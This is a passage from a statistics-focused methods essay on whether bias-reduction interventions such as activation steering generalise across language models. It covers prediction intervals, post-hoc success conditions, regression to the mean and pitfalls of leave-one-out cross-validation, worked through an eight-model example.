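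The position of the heads varied much more between models. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A steering method that relies on a fixed layer could therefore miss its target even in a copy trained on identical data. The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured what the heads attend to but did not test how they affect the model's predictions (the functional axis).

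Results diverge further when models have less in common. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study of how models choose between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. It reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but individual attention heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of altering heads also varied with the model's architecture and with the prompt's wording and subject.

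Similar training predicts some things well, such as when a simple mechanism appears, and others badly. In fairness research, even copies of BERT that differed only in their seeds varied widely in how they handled pronouns. A team that wants to argue that similarly trained models will respond similarly should test this on the outcome in its own claim. Pythia is useful for this because its developers released copies trained from several seeds. If steering lowered the bias score by similar amounts in nine Pythia copies, the team could reasonably generalise across seeds, but not to other model families.

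### The average model and the next model

Counting successes ignores their size. The eight changes in the running example average −0.0375, with a standard deviation s of 0.037. The 95 per cent interval for the average effect is

−0.0375 ± 2.36 × s / √8

or about −0.068 to −0.007. The factor 2.36 replaces the usual 1.96 because the team estimates the spread from only eight models. This interval excludes zero, so the team might report that the method works on average.

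Someone who plans to use the method on a ninth model needs a prediction interval, which covers the likely result for a single new case. Its formula adds the variation between models to the uncertainty about the average:

−0.0375 ± 2.36 × s × √(1 + 1/8)

This gives a range of about −0.13 to +0.055. The ninth model's score could fall by nearly twice as much as model A's did, or rise by more than any score in the table did. If the changes follow a bell curve, the chance of a rise is a little under one in five.

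Testing more models would keep narrowing the interval for the average, but the prediction interval would soon stop shrinking. With hundreds of models, the prediction interval would still run from about −0.11 to +0.035 if the average and spread stayed the same. A report that gives only the interval for the average can make a method look far more dependable than it is for any one user.

The evidence for an average effect depends on including Model A, the model for which the team designed the method. Without it, the average is −0.033 and its interval runs from −0.067 to +0.002, which now includes zero. The prediction interval widens to between −0.13 and +0.065.

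The spread between the eight changes also includes measurement noise, so a team has to measure each model well before it can say how much models differ. If every model were as noisy as model A, 200 questions in one layout would produce a standard deviation of about 0.043 from noise alone, and the observed spread of 0.037 would be no evidence that the models respond differently. With 2,000 questions in ten layouts, noise would contribute only about 0.013, and most of the spread would be real.

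### How often two studies would agree

In *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, Matteucci and Neumann (2026) define a study's external validity as the probability that two independent repetitions of it, of the same size, would give similar results.

To calculate this, a researcher first separates the fixed factors, which are held constant, from the random factors, across which the claim should generalise. In the running example, the test and the method would be fixed and the model would be random. The researcher then chooses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two results are, where 1 means identical. The choice of kernel depends on the research question. A team comparing steering, a plain instruction and a rival method could score whether two models rank all three in the same order, or only whether the same method comes first.

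The distance between two studies, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, comes from average similarities:

MMD² = average within study 1 + average within study 2 − 2 × average between the studies

External validity is the probability that this distance is no greater than a tolerance the researcher has chosen.

The calculation is simple if the only question is whether each model improved. If the similarity is 1 when two models both improved or both failed to, and 0 otherwise, the MMD is √2 times the difference between the two studies' success rates. Suppose that 75 per cent of all models would improve, as six of the eight in the table did. Two studies of eight randomly chosen models each would then have success counts within one model of each other only 62 per cent of the time. Each study would need roughly 90 models for their success rates to be within the same margin (12.5 percentage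 points) 95 per cent of the time.

Other questions need fewer cases. Matteucci and Neumann simulated a study that ranks 32 ways of converting categories into numbers for a machine-learning program, with datasets as the random factor. They added ten datasets at a time and estimated after each batch how many they would need for 95 per cent agreement. After 20 datasets the estimate was 13, so they stopped. With 30 or 40 datasets the estimate would have been 12. This works because the typical distance between the results of two studies is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their size, so researchers can use a small preliminary study to predict how large the full one should be.

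The measure describes agreement only within the pool of conditions the researcher samples from, so if the pool contains only small Llama models, a high value gives no information about Gemma. It also counts agreement of any kind. In a case study of language models, Matteucci and Neumann found some tasks with almost perfect external validity at every sample size, which can happen when most models fail most of the questions and therefore tie. A bias test on which all models answer "unknown" would score equally high for the same reason.

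### Choosing three or four models

Very few teams can test 90 models. With four, even a perfect record leaves an upper bound of 53 per cent, so there is little to gain from drawing them at random. It is better to choose models that are likely to expose a failure. A sensible set of four would be:

- the model on which the team develops the method
- a model of similar size from a different developer
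- a close relative of the development model that differs in size or in later training
- a model as close as possible to the ones people would use the method on

The model from another developer is the most important addition, because it tests whether the effect depends on one company's data and methods. The close relative adds least to a general claim, so a team that can test only three models should drop it. But when results differ, the close relative makes the cause easiest to find, because there are fewer possible explanations. If steering works on model A and fails on another developer's model, the cause could be the training text, the tokenizer, the later training or the design. If it fails on a version of model A that differs only in later training, the team can look for the cause there.

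Further training of a base model can change results in either direction. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average in models with further training than in their base versions, while task vectors worked worse. A result for a base model is therefore weak evidence about the chat version that the public uses.

The models should also have a range of starting scores, since a method can't remove much bias from a model that shows little. The team should write down its choices and reasons before it runs anything, then report every model on the list. If it quietly replaces a model on which the method failed, the remaining successes are very weak evidence that the method generalises.

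A claim about one named model does not require a sample of models. A hospital that plans to use model G needs to test model G carefully in its own setting, and a study of twenty other models would be a poor substitute.

### From small open models to large closed ones

Most evidence about steering and weight editing comes from open models, many of them small. But many people use large closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's servers, and whether the methods would work on those models is usually a guess.

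Karvonen and Marks tested closed models for bias but could not apply their steering method to them. When the prompt described Meta's company culture and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. This is direct evidence that the bias extended to the large commercial models of 2025, but the evidence for the steering method comes only from open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters.

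There is no general rule about size either. In *Steering off Course*, task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, but DoLa improved none of the three models with 70 billion or more and made two of them worse. Karvonen and Marks's method degraded the smaller Gemma-3 model more than the larger one. A team can look for a trend by testing several sizes of one family, up to the largest it can afford. But a trend between 1 and 30 billion parameters may not continue in a much larger model whose developer also trained it differently.

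Closed models can also change without notice. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), which compares how models respond to African American and Standard American English, limits its findings to the models and versions it tested, partly because providers update their models. Even when a study tests a closed model directly, its report therefore needs to give the test date and, if the company provides one, the version number.

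A team whose method is a prompt or an output filter should test it on closed models before making any claim about them. The developer of a closed model could test steering internally. Without such a test, the accurate description of a method's effect on large closed models is "untested".

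## Handling conditions of success found after the results

The range for a ninth model runs from a large drop to a rise, which is too wide to help anyone decide whether to use the method. A condition of success could narrow it. If steering works only when a model's starting score is above 0.08, as the team's abstract suggests, users can measure that score and know what to expect.

Researchers usually find such conditions after an intervention works on some models and fails on others, by looking for a feature that separates the two groups. They have many features to choose from, including the number of parameters or layers, starting bias, release date, and whether the developer trained the model to follow instructions. Whether the resulting condition counts as evidence depends on when the researchers wrote it down and what they did next.

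| Condition | What the team did | What tests the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Wrote down the rule before running the models | All the results, except any from models used to develop the method |
| Found, then tested | Noticed the rule in its results, then predicted the outcome for held-out models | Only the results from the held-out models |
| Only found | Noticed the rule in its results and stopped there | Nothing so far |

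The running example's rule is in the last row. It may still be true.

### Searching without noticing it

In *HARKing*, Kerr (1998) gave that name to "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, also counts dropping a hypothesis after seeing the results without acknowledging it. A team can avoid HARKing by reporting that it noticed the condition of success after seeing the results. This makes the report honest but doesn't strengthen the evidence for the condition.

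Researchers can also have this problem without searching for a pattern. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on maths problems about health care or the military. The researchers could explain an effect found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, and an effect found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. They run one analysis and feel that they had no choice, but different data would have led them to a different analysis and an equally plausible explanation.

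The team may have examined only one feature, the starting score, and stopped because it separated the models. But if the starting score had failed, the team would probably have tried size, depth and instruction tuning, and it could have found a reason why any of them should matter. The relevant number of features is therefore the number the team would have been willing to try, which is hard even for the team to know afterwards.

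### How often an irrelevant feature fits

Suppose a feature has no connection with whether steering works. If we rank the eight models by this feature, the two failures are equally likely to be in any of the 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of positions. A threshold separates the failures from the successes perfectly only if the failures are in the bottom two or top two positions, so the probability is 2/28, or 1 in 14.

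With n independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the models is

1 − (13/14)^n

The same calculation for other results gives the following chances of a perfect but meaningless rule:

| Successes and failures | One feature | Ten features | Twenty features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 25% | 94% | over 99% |
| 6 and 2 | 7% | 52% | 77% |
| 4 and 4 | 3% | 25% | 44% |
| 2 and 2 | 33% | 98% | over 99% |
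| 15 and 5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If an intervention succeeds on six models and fails on two, a team that considers ten irrelevant features is more likely than not to find a rule that fits the results perfectly. With two successes and two failures, it will almost certainly find one. Testing twenty models nearly removes the problem, but few teams have the resources to do that.

Real features are not independent (larger models tend to have more layers, for example), so ten of them give fewer chances to find a rule than the table implies. But a team gains chances if it combines features, as in "instruction-tuned models above 7 billion parameters", or accepts an exception. A rule that fits at least seven of the eight models is far easier to find than a perfect one. Of the 28 possible arrangements of the two failures, 15 allow such a rule, so a single irrelevant feature produces one 54 per cent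 of the time.

Stating a direction beforehand helps a little. If the team had predicted that steering would fail on the models with the lowest values, only one of the 28 arrangements would count as a perfect fit. A perfect fit still leaves the cutoff uncertain. The team reported 0.08, but any value between 0.07 and 0.09 separates its models equally well.

### Why a high starting score can look like a cause

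These probabilities don't apply to the starting score, because the team subtracts it to calculate the change. If chance makes a model's starting score too high, its next score will probably be lower, and the model will seem to improve. The reverse happens if chance makes the starting score too low. This is called regression to the mean. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, a guide for early trials of cell therapies, points out that it occurs whenever repeated measurements are imperfectly correlated.

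Let x be a model's starting score, m the average starting score and r the correlation between two measurements of the same untouched models. If steering truly changes every model's score by the same amount d, and the scores are equally spread out both times, the expected change is

d − (1 − r)(x − m)

The team can estimate r from the noise, because 1 − r equals the variance of the change due to noise divided by twice the variance of the starting scores. With 200 questions in one layout, the change due to noise and the eight starting scores both have a standard deviation of about 0.043, so r is about 0.5. The table compares the team's results with this formula's predictions for a method that has no effect and for one that lowers every score by 0.0375, the average drop in the running example.

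| Model | Score before | Measured change | Expected, no effect | Expected, same effect on every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.07 | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.09 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| E | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| F | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| A | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| G | 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| H | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

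A useless method would appear to help models with high starting scores and harm those with low ones. A method that works equally well on every model would appear to help H the most and B not at all. The measured changes are all within about 0.03 of the last column, a difference smaller than the noise in a single change. This small test therefore gives the team no good evidence that the starting score affects how well steering works.

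A larger test could provide such evidence. With 2,000 questions in ten layouts, r would be about 0.95, and regression to the mean would shift each model's change by at most about 0.003, so something else would have to explain Model B's rise.

Medical researchers have made this mistake before. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) recount in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that many trials of blood-pressure drugs seemed to show the drugs were more potent in patients with very high blood pressure, but the relationship disappeared under more suitable analyses.

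One remedy is to measure the untouched models twice, using different questions each time. The team uses the first score only to sort the models into those above and below 0.08, and uses the second as the "before" score when calculating the change. Luck in the first score then can't affect the change. If B and C still fail to improve, regression to the mean is not the reason. The method makes a real relationship look weaker, because noise in the first score puts some models in the wrong group. Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction that avoids this problem, but it requires an accurate estimate of the noise.

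Comparing the two untouched measurements also shows how large a relationship appears without any treatment. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* includes this check in an analysis of drugs that stop exercise from narrowing the airways. Patients who reacted more strongly to exercise on a placebo benefited more from the drug, by 0.69 points for each extra point of reaction. The same calculation between two placebo tests taken by 45 participants gave only 0.15. Most of the relationship was therefore real, so a repeated baseline can also support a rule.

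### A published rule about starting bias

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, proposes a rule much like the team's, but for conventional classifiers rather than language models. The intervention gives each group its own cutoff for a positive decision, such as a loan approval. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates of positive decisions. The intervention narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it started above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05.

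The evidence for the rule is weak for models that start with a small gap. The gap can't be negative, so when it starts at 0.005 or 0.009, as it did in two of the three failures, almost any disturbance will widen it. In the third failure it rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. Intervening on such models may be pointless, as the rule implies, but the reason could just be that a gap near zero has little room to shrink.

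At the high end, Narla found reasons for all five exceptions. Four came from datasets where groups with fewer than 30 test records, in one case a single defendant, determined the gap. The fifth disappeared when Narla chose the cutoffs on data the model had not been trained on. These sensible checks raise the number of combinations that fit the rule from 9 to 13 of 14, or to all 14 if both kinds of check count. But the reported checks cover only 12 of the 21 combinations, including all five exceptions and none of the four that started below 0.05. Checks run mainly on exceptions tend to improve a rule's record, because they are less likely to find errors in results that already fit. Five of the 14 combinations also use the same law-school data. The evidence supports about as much as Narla recommends, which is to use the rule as a guide to where to look and still check each model's result.

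### Conditions and settings in studies of language models

*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairGap, a benchmark for language models that recommend films, books and games. FairGap changes one sentence in the prompt, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man", and measures how much the list of recommendations changes (the output shift) and how much the model's activations change (the internal shift). Lu and colleagues then removed the gender direction from five layers and measured both shifts again.

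| Model and domain | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

In all three cases, steering reduced the internal shift but made the recommendations more unequal. This is a useful warning, although it comes from two models by one developer.

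Lu and colleagues also divide six conditions into two regimes. They consider steering appropriate for the internal problem, though not for the output, where the internal shift starts at 0.003 or more, and harmful where it starts at 0.001 or less. But they measured steering in only the three conditions above. They estimated the other three by assuming that the internal shift would fall 7.8-fold, as it had on Qwen3-32B. Because those three estimates are based on an earlier result, they can't be independent evidence for the two regimes.

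This leaves one measured condition in the low regime and two in the high regime, both from the same model. An irrelevant feature would separate one case from the other two by chance two-thirds of the time. Model size and model generation also separate the low condition from the two high ones, so the data do not favor internal shift over either as the explanation.

The cutoffs also depend on how researchers measure internal shift. For Llama-8B with the gender prompts for films, the shift was 0.0070 at the last word piece of the prompt, 0.0398 over the words that name the gender, and about 0.00005 when averaged over the whole prompt. Either of the first two measurements would put the model in the high regime, but the last would put it in the low regime.

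In the same table, Lu and colleagues recommend an improved prompt in all six conditions. In the three rows marked as measured, the improved prompt lowers the output shift by 5 per cent each time, the same figure they assume for their estimates. Their advice about prompts is therefore best treated as untested until they publish the underlying measurements. The regimes need the same caution that they apply elsewhere to their correlations. They report 18 across six model families, only one of them nominally significant, and warn against reading that one as a trend.

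*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about what was not tested. The study concerns language, not social bias. The researchers removed the part of a model's activations that represents the language of a maths problem, and counted how often the model still answered correctly and in the right language. Of the 37 configurations they tried on Qwen2.5-7B, three scored higher than the unmodified model. The best, which removed a single direction, raised the score from 62.62 to 64.22 per cent.

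Punglia and colleagues suggest that a narrow edit works where a broad one fails, but add that their experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. They also acknowledge that they chose and evaluated the winning setting on the same benchmark, so it needs confirmation on held-out data. One of the 37 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the correction doesn't reduce the selection bias in the estimated gain of 1.60 points. Even if 37 independent settings all had no effect, the best would on average appear about 2.1 standard errors better than the untouched model.

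A team can avoid part of this problem by choosing a setting on one model and keeping it for the rest. Jahan did this in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), using a method that removes a few directions from the output of selected attention heads. Jahan compared removing 1, 2, 4 and 8 directions in a pilot on BERT, then used 4 for all the models.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
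|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.51 | 77% |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 6.95 | 53% |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 9.78 | 36% |
| BERT | 45.97 | 19.14 | 58% |

Every model except BERT can count as held out for this choice, and the gap fell on all three. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, so the two GPT-2 models are the better test. However, Jahan used the same sentences to select the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that a full evaluation would need separate data for each.

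Jahan notes that the largest absolute drop was on BERT, the model that started with the most bias, but rightly doesn't turn this into a rule. Among the other three models, the drop was larger when the starting gap was smaller. A rule that higher starting bias leads to a larger drop would therefore depend on BERT alone, which Jahan also used to choose the setting.

### Freezing the rule and testing it

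To turn a condition it has only found into one it has tested, the team should take these steps:

1. List every feature it examined, including those that did not separate the models, and any others it would have accepted as an explanation. Readers can then work out how easily chance could have produced the rule.
2. Freeze the rule in a dated public document before running any new model. "Works on models with high bias" is too vague. The document should give the cutoff, the test, the number of questions and layouts, how the team will choose the steering layer and strength, and how large a drop counts as success.
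3. Choose new models from other families, on both sides of the cutoff. Measure their starting scores, write down a prediction for each, and only then apply the method.
4. Publish every prediction beside its outcome, including the misses. If the team changes the rule to accommodate a miss, the new rule is again one that it has only found.

The choice of models in step 3 makes a large difference. Suppose steering works on 75 per cent of models, whatever their starting score. If the team tests four new models that all start above 0.08, the rule predicts four successes and will be right about all of them 32 per cent of the time. If the team tests two models above the cutoff and two below, the rule also predicts two failures, and the chance of four correct predictions falls to 3.5 per cent. That chance can't exceed about 6 per cent, whatever the overall success rate. Three correct predictions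 out of four would be weak support, because a worthless rule would do at least that well 27 per cent of the time.

Gelman and Loken use the term "pre-publication replication" for an exploratory experiment followed by a confirmatory one with a fixed protocol. A team that can't run new models can still check the rule by leaving out each of the eight models in turn, but this test is weaker because the team has already seen all eight results.

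Until the team has done one of these things, it could write in its abstract: "The score fell on six of eight models. The two exceptions had the lowest starting scores, a pattern we noticed afterwards and have not tested."

### The case for exploring

A common objection is that researchers discover mechanisms by exploring, and that strict rules would stop them from learning from their data. Gelman and Loken largely agree, writing that their most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time" and that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their projects. They often study elections and economies, where nobody can collect a second dataset on request.

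Some critics also doubt that HARKing does much damage. *The Costs of HARKing* concludes that the twelve harms Kerr proposed are misconceived, wrongly attributed to HARKing, unsupported by evidence, or proposed without considering the protection that peer review and public data provide. Kerr had conceded that it was an open question whether the harms exceed the benefits.

Conditions of success found after the results can be real. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* notes that medical researchers recognise patients' baseline risk as an important reason why trials of the same treatment differ. A team that refused to look for such conditions would miss them. If it noticed that steering failed on its two least biased models and didn't report this, it would also withhold a useful clue from others.

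The objection is a good argument for exploring the results and publishing what one finds, but it doesn't justify the sentence in the team's abstract that presents a possible limit on where the method works as an established one. Peer reviewers can't correct this unless they know how many features the team considered, and public data on eight models can't show what would happen on a ninth. Language models are also much easier to obtain than elections, so a team that has run a method on eight of them can usually run it on four more.

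Even a strong first result can fail such a test. Gelman and Loken describe a study by Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and statistically significant link between perceptual judgement and political attitudes. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment on a large new sample with the whole analysis fixed in advance. Based on the first result, the new study had a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting the effect, but it did not.

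## Using leave-one-out estimates when there are few models

A team that can't run new models can hide one of its eight results, work out the rule from the other seven, and check whether the rule predicts the hidden one. Doing this for each model in turn is leave-one-out cross-validation. Researchers favour it for small samples because each version of the rule still draws on nearly all the data. The procedure has five steps:

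1. Set one case aside.
2. Using only the other cases, repeat every step that depended on the results, including the choice of feature and cutoff.
3. Predict the result for the omitted case and write it down.
4. Put the case back and omit the next one, until every case has had its turn.
5. Compare the predictions with the actual results, and with what a trivial rule would have predicted.

### Three analyses with one name

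The sentence "we validated our result with leave-one-out" could describe any of three analyses.

| What the team leaves out | What it recalculates | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| A question or template | One model's bias score | Whether a few questions drive that score |
| A model, to test a rule | The rule, from the other models | How well the rule predicts a model outside its data |
| A model, to check an average | The average effect | Whether one model drives the average |

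Leaving out questions checks how much a model's score depends on particular questions in the test. If model A answers 2,000 questions from 100 templates, removing one template of 20 questions can move its score of 0.12 by only about 0.01, so no single template could account for a drop of 0.07. The team gets 100 recalculated scores this way, but they all come from model A, so they provide no evidence about model B.

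Leaving out a model to check an average involves no prediction either. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, used this check in a study of reasoning, not fairness. They changed one value in an arithmetic problem and tested whether the model's answer changed to match. Some researchers run this kind of test only on problems the model originally got right. Pan and Pan found that this restriction raised the score of all four models with imperfect accuracy, by 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A pooled test across the four gave z = 5.19, and the effect stayed significant whichever model they removed, though z fell to 2.24 (p = 0.025) without GLM-5.3.

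GLM-5.3 answered 1,000 of the 1,600 problems, so some of the fall in z comes from having less data. If the effect were equally strong in the other three models, z would still have fallen to about 5.19 × √(600/1,600), or 3.2. The rest of the fall reflects weaker effects in the other models, only one of which (deepseek-v4-flash) was significant by itself. "Significant after every removal" is accurate, but readers learn much more from the size of the remaining effect. All four models also come from two companies, so removing one always leaves another from the same company.

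In the running example, the average change is −0.0375. Removing one model at a time gives averages between −0.031 and −0.046, so the average is fairly stable. But the 95 per cent interval includes zero when A, F, G or H is removed, so the result's statistical significance depends on including all four.

### Seven correct predictions out of eight

To test its rule, the team needs a procedure for setting the cutoff. Suppose the team places it midway between the highest starting score among the failures and the lowest among the successes. With all eight models, this gives 0.08, the figure in the team's abstract.

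| Omitted model | Starting score | Cutoff from the other seven | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.03 | 0.08 | No improvement | No improvement |
| C | 0.07 | 0.06 | Improvement | No improvement |
| D | 0.09 | 0.085 | Improvement | Improvement |
| E | 0.10 | 0.08 | Improvement | Improvement |
| F | 0.11 | 0.08 | Improvement | Improvement |
| A | 0.12 | 0.08 | Improvement | Improvement |
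| G | 0.14 | 0.08 | Improvement | Improvement |
| H | 0.17 | 0.08 | Improvement | Improvement |

Seven of the eight predictions are correct. The prediction for C is wrong because, without C, the highest failing score is B's 0.03 and the cutoff drops to 0.06.

The rule is right for seven of the eight models, an accuracy of 88 per cent, while always guessing "improvement" is right for six. The two sets of predictions differ only on B, so only one model gives any reason to prefer the rule. The exact 95 per cent interval for seven correct out of eight runs from about 47 to 99.7 per cent. If each guess had a 75 per cent chance of being right, the probability of getting at least seven right would be about 37 per cent, and the probability of getting all eight right would be 10 per cent. Even a perfect score on eight models would therefore not rule out guessing at the usual 5 per cent level.

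The team also used three different cutoffs to make the seven correct predictions, so those predictions don't measure the accuracy of the 0.08 cutoff. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* that cross-validation evaluates the method of producing a rule, not the final rule. Here, it evaluates the method of putting the cutoff midway between the groups, applied to seven models at a time.

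### Choosing the feature again each time

The seven-out-of-eight result has a worse problem, which machine-learning researchers call leakage. The team chose the starting score because it separated the successes from the failures in all eight models, so that choice already used each result the team later held out.

In this case leakage almost guarantees a good score, so a good score is weak evidence that the feature is relevant. When a feature separates all eight models perfectly, hiding a model can change its prediction only if that model lies next to the cutoff. Only C and D do, so the score can't fall below six out of eight, even if the feature is irrelevant. The midway procedure misclassifies both only if the gap between them is narrower than the gaps on either side.

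The remedy is step 2 of the procedure, which the team skipped. Each time it hides a model, it has to choose again from its full list of features, using only the other seven models. Suppose the team had also considered size, but discarded it because it doesn't separate all eight models. Of the two failures, C is the largest model and B is in the middle. When the team hides B, C is the only failure left, and size separates the remaining seven as well as the starting score does. If the team breaks ties in favour of size, it wrongly predicts that B will improve. Its score falls to six out of eight, the same as always guessing "improvement".

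Such ties would be common. With ten irrelevant features, the chance that at least one perfectly separates the remaining seven models is 97 per cent when the hidden model is a failure and 63 per cent when it is a success. The team therefore needs to write down how it will break ties before it starts.

Settings such as steering strength need the same treatment if the team chose them by their results. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite experiments in which the cross-validated score of the best of many settings was too high, often by 5 to 10 per cent in samples of under 100. The standard remedy, nested cross-validation, repeats the whole choice within each round. They also propose a method that needs less computation. It keeps every setting's predictions, repeatedly draws a random sample of cases, picks the setting that does best on that sample, and scores it on the cases left out.

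Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, shows how large the inflation can get in brain imaging. He took recordings of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no analysis should have been right more than half the time. When he ran almost 50 standard analyses on all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44 to 52 per cent. With only four sessions, one reached 71 per cent, so a researcher who tried them all and published only the best would have reported an effect that did not exist.

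A team can repeat its choice of feature with a model left out only if it can write down the rule it used to choose. If it noticed the pattern by looking at the table, it can't say what it would have noticed without model C. In that case, it can report leave-one-out only as a check on the cutoff, treating the feature as fixed.

### Overlapping training sets

The exact interval and the 37 per cent both assume that the eight predictions are independent, but they aren't, because any two sets of seven models share six. C and D together set the cutoff in six of the eight rounds, so an error in either model's starting score would affect all six predictions.

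Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the uncertainty. Let σ² be the variance of a single prediction error and γ the covariance between the errors for two different cases. With n cases, the variance of the average error in leave-one-out is

σ²/n + (n − 1)γ/n

The usual variance formula includes only the first term, so it omits the correlation between errors. With eight models and a correlation of just 0.1, the true variance is 1.7 times what that formula gives.

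No method estimates γ from the data without bias for every kind of data. If μ is the expected error, the average squared error estimates σ² + μ², and the average product of two different errors estimates γ + μ². Combining them with the weights in the formula gives the variance plus μ², so the team would have to subtract μ². But the team has only one average error, and the square of that average overestimates μ² by exactly the variance the team is trying to find. Unbiased estimates exist for some statistical models. In simulations by Bengio and Grandvalet, the part of the variance due to γ was large in small samples. When the data contained outliers, it stayed as large as the part due to σ² even with many more cases.

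Varoquaux gives rough figures for the total error in cross-validated accuracy when a program sorts cases into two groups. The estimate is typically within 15 percentage points of the truth with 30 cases, 10 points with 100, and 3 points with 1,000, and about one estimate in ten falls outside these ranges. If the 100 predictions were independent, the range would be only 7 points. He also found that error bars calculated from the spread between rounds were at best 70 per cent as wide as they should be. These figures come from brain imaging and simulations, and none covers a sample as small as eight, but they suggest that the team should report at least as much uncertainty as the interval from 47 to 99.7 per cent.

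Bayesian statisticians often use leave-one-out to compare two explanations of the same data, for example that the effect of steering depends on the starting score, or that it doesn't. For each omitted model, both explanations assign a probability to the change that the team measured, and the statistician adds up the differences between the logarithms of these probabilities. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, used simulated data with known answers to study how far to trust this total. They found that its usual standard error is often too small, and is least reliable when the two explanations make similar predictions, when there are outliers that neither allows for, and when there are few observations. They conclude that the method can't reliably detect small differences in a small sample. Eight language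 models are a small sample, so a total two standard errors in favour of the explanation that includes the starting score would be much weaker evidence than it looks.

### A built-in bias against the average

Leave-one-out can also make predictions look worse than they are. Suppose the team ignores the starting score and predicts each model's change by the average change of the other seven. The team then predicts the largest drop, 0.046, for B, whose score rose most (by 0.02), and the smallest drop, 0.031, for H, whose score fell most (by 0.08).

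This happens with any data. If y is the omitted value and m the average of all n values, the average of the rest is

m − (y − m)/(n − 1)

The higher the omitted value, the lower the prediction, so the correlation between predictions and results is exactly −1. The prediction error is

y − [m − (y − m)/(n − 1)] = (y − m) × n/(n − 1)

R-squared is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from m. Every error is n/(n − 1) times the distance from m, so

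R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))²

Predicting each held-out model's value with the mean of the others gives a leave-one-out R² of −0.31 for eight models and −0.56 for five, whatever the values are. Someone who expects a useless predictor to score 0 will misread both figures.

Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016), in *A note on adjusting R^2 for using with cross-validation*, give this proof and a simple correction, measuring the distances from the average of the other cases instead of from m. The plain average then scores exactly 0.

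The problem can be more extreme in classification. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) describes something Ron Kohavi observed in 1995 about data with equally many cases in each class. If four models improve and four don't, hiding a success leaves three successes and four failures, so a majority vote predicts failure. Hiding a failure makes the vote predict success, so it is wrong every time and scores 0 per cent. Compared with that baseline, even random guessing could look impressive. In the running example, the successes stay in the majority whichever model the team hides, so the baseline of six out of eight is sound.

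Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call the general problem distributional bias and show that it affects ordinary machine-learning methods, because most of them pull their predictions towards the average of their training data. They measured how often each method ranked a positive case above a negative one in random data, where the correct score is 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.23 on average, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method each scored 0.48. A dummy program that returned only the average of its training labels, with the sign reversed, exploited the bias to get a perfect score of 1.

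Each time a case is left out, the correction also removes a random case of the opposite class from the training data, so every training set has the same class balance. On random data, this brought logistic regression's score back to 0.5. On 49 public datasets, each cut to 50 cases, the median score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. In four analyses based on published medical studies, scores rose by 0.005 to 0.021. The correction works less well for predicting quantities, because there is often no case whose removal exactly restores the average.

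The bias matters most when a team uses leave-one-out to choose between methods. It lowers scores most for cautious methods, which stay close to the average, so the team will tend to choose a more complicated method that overfits. In one of the medical datasets, the most cautious settings scored 0 under ordinary leave-one-out but were among the best after the correction.

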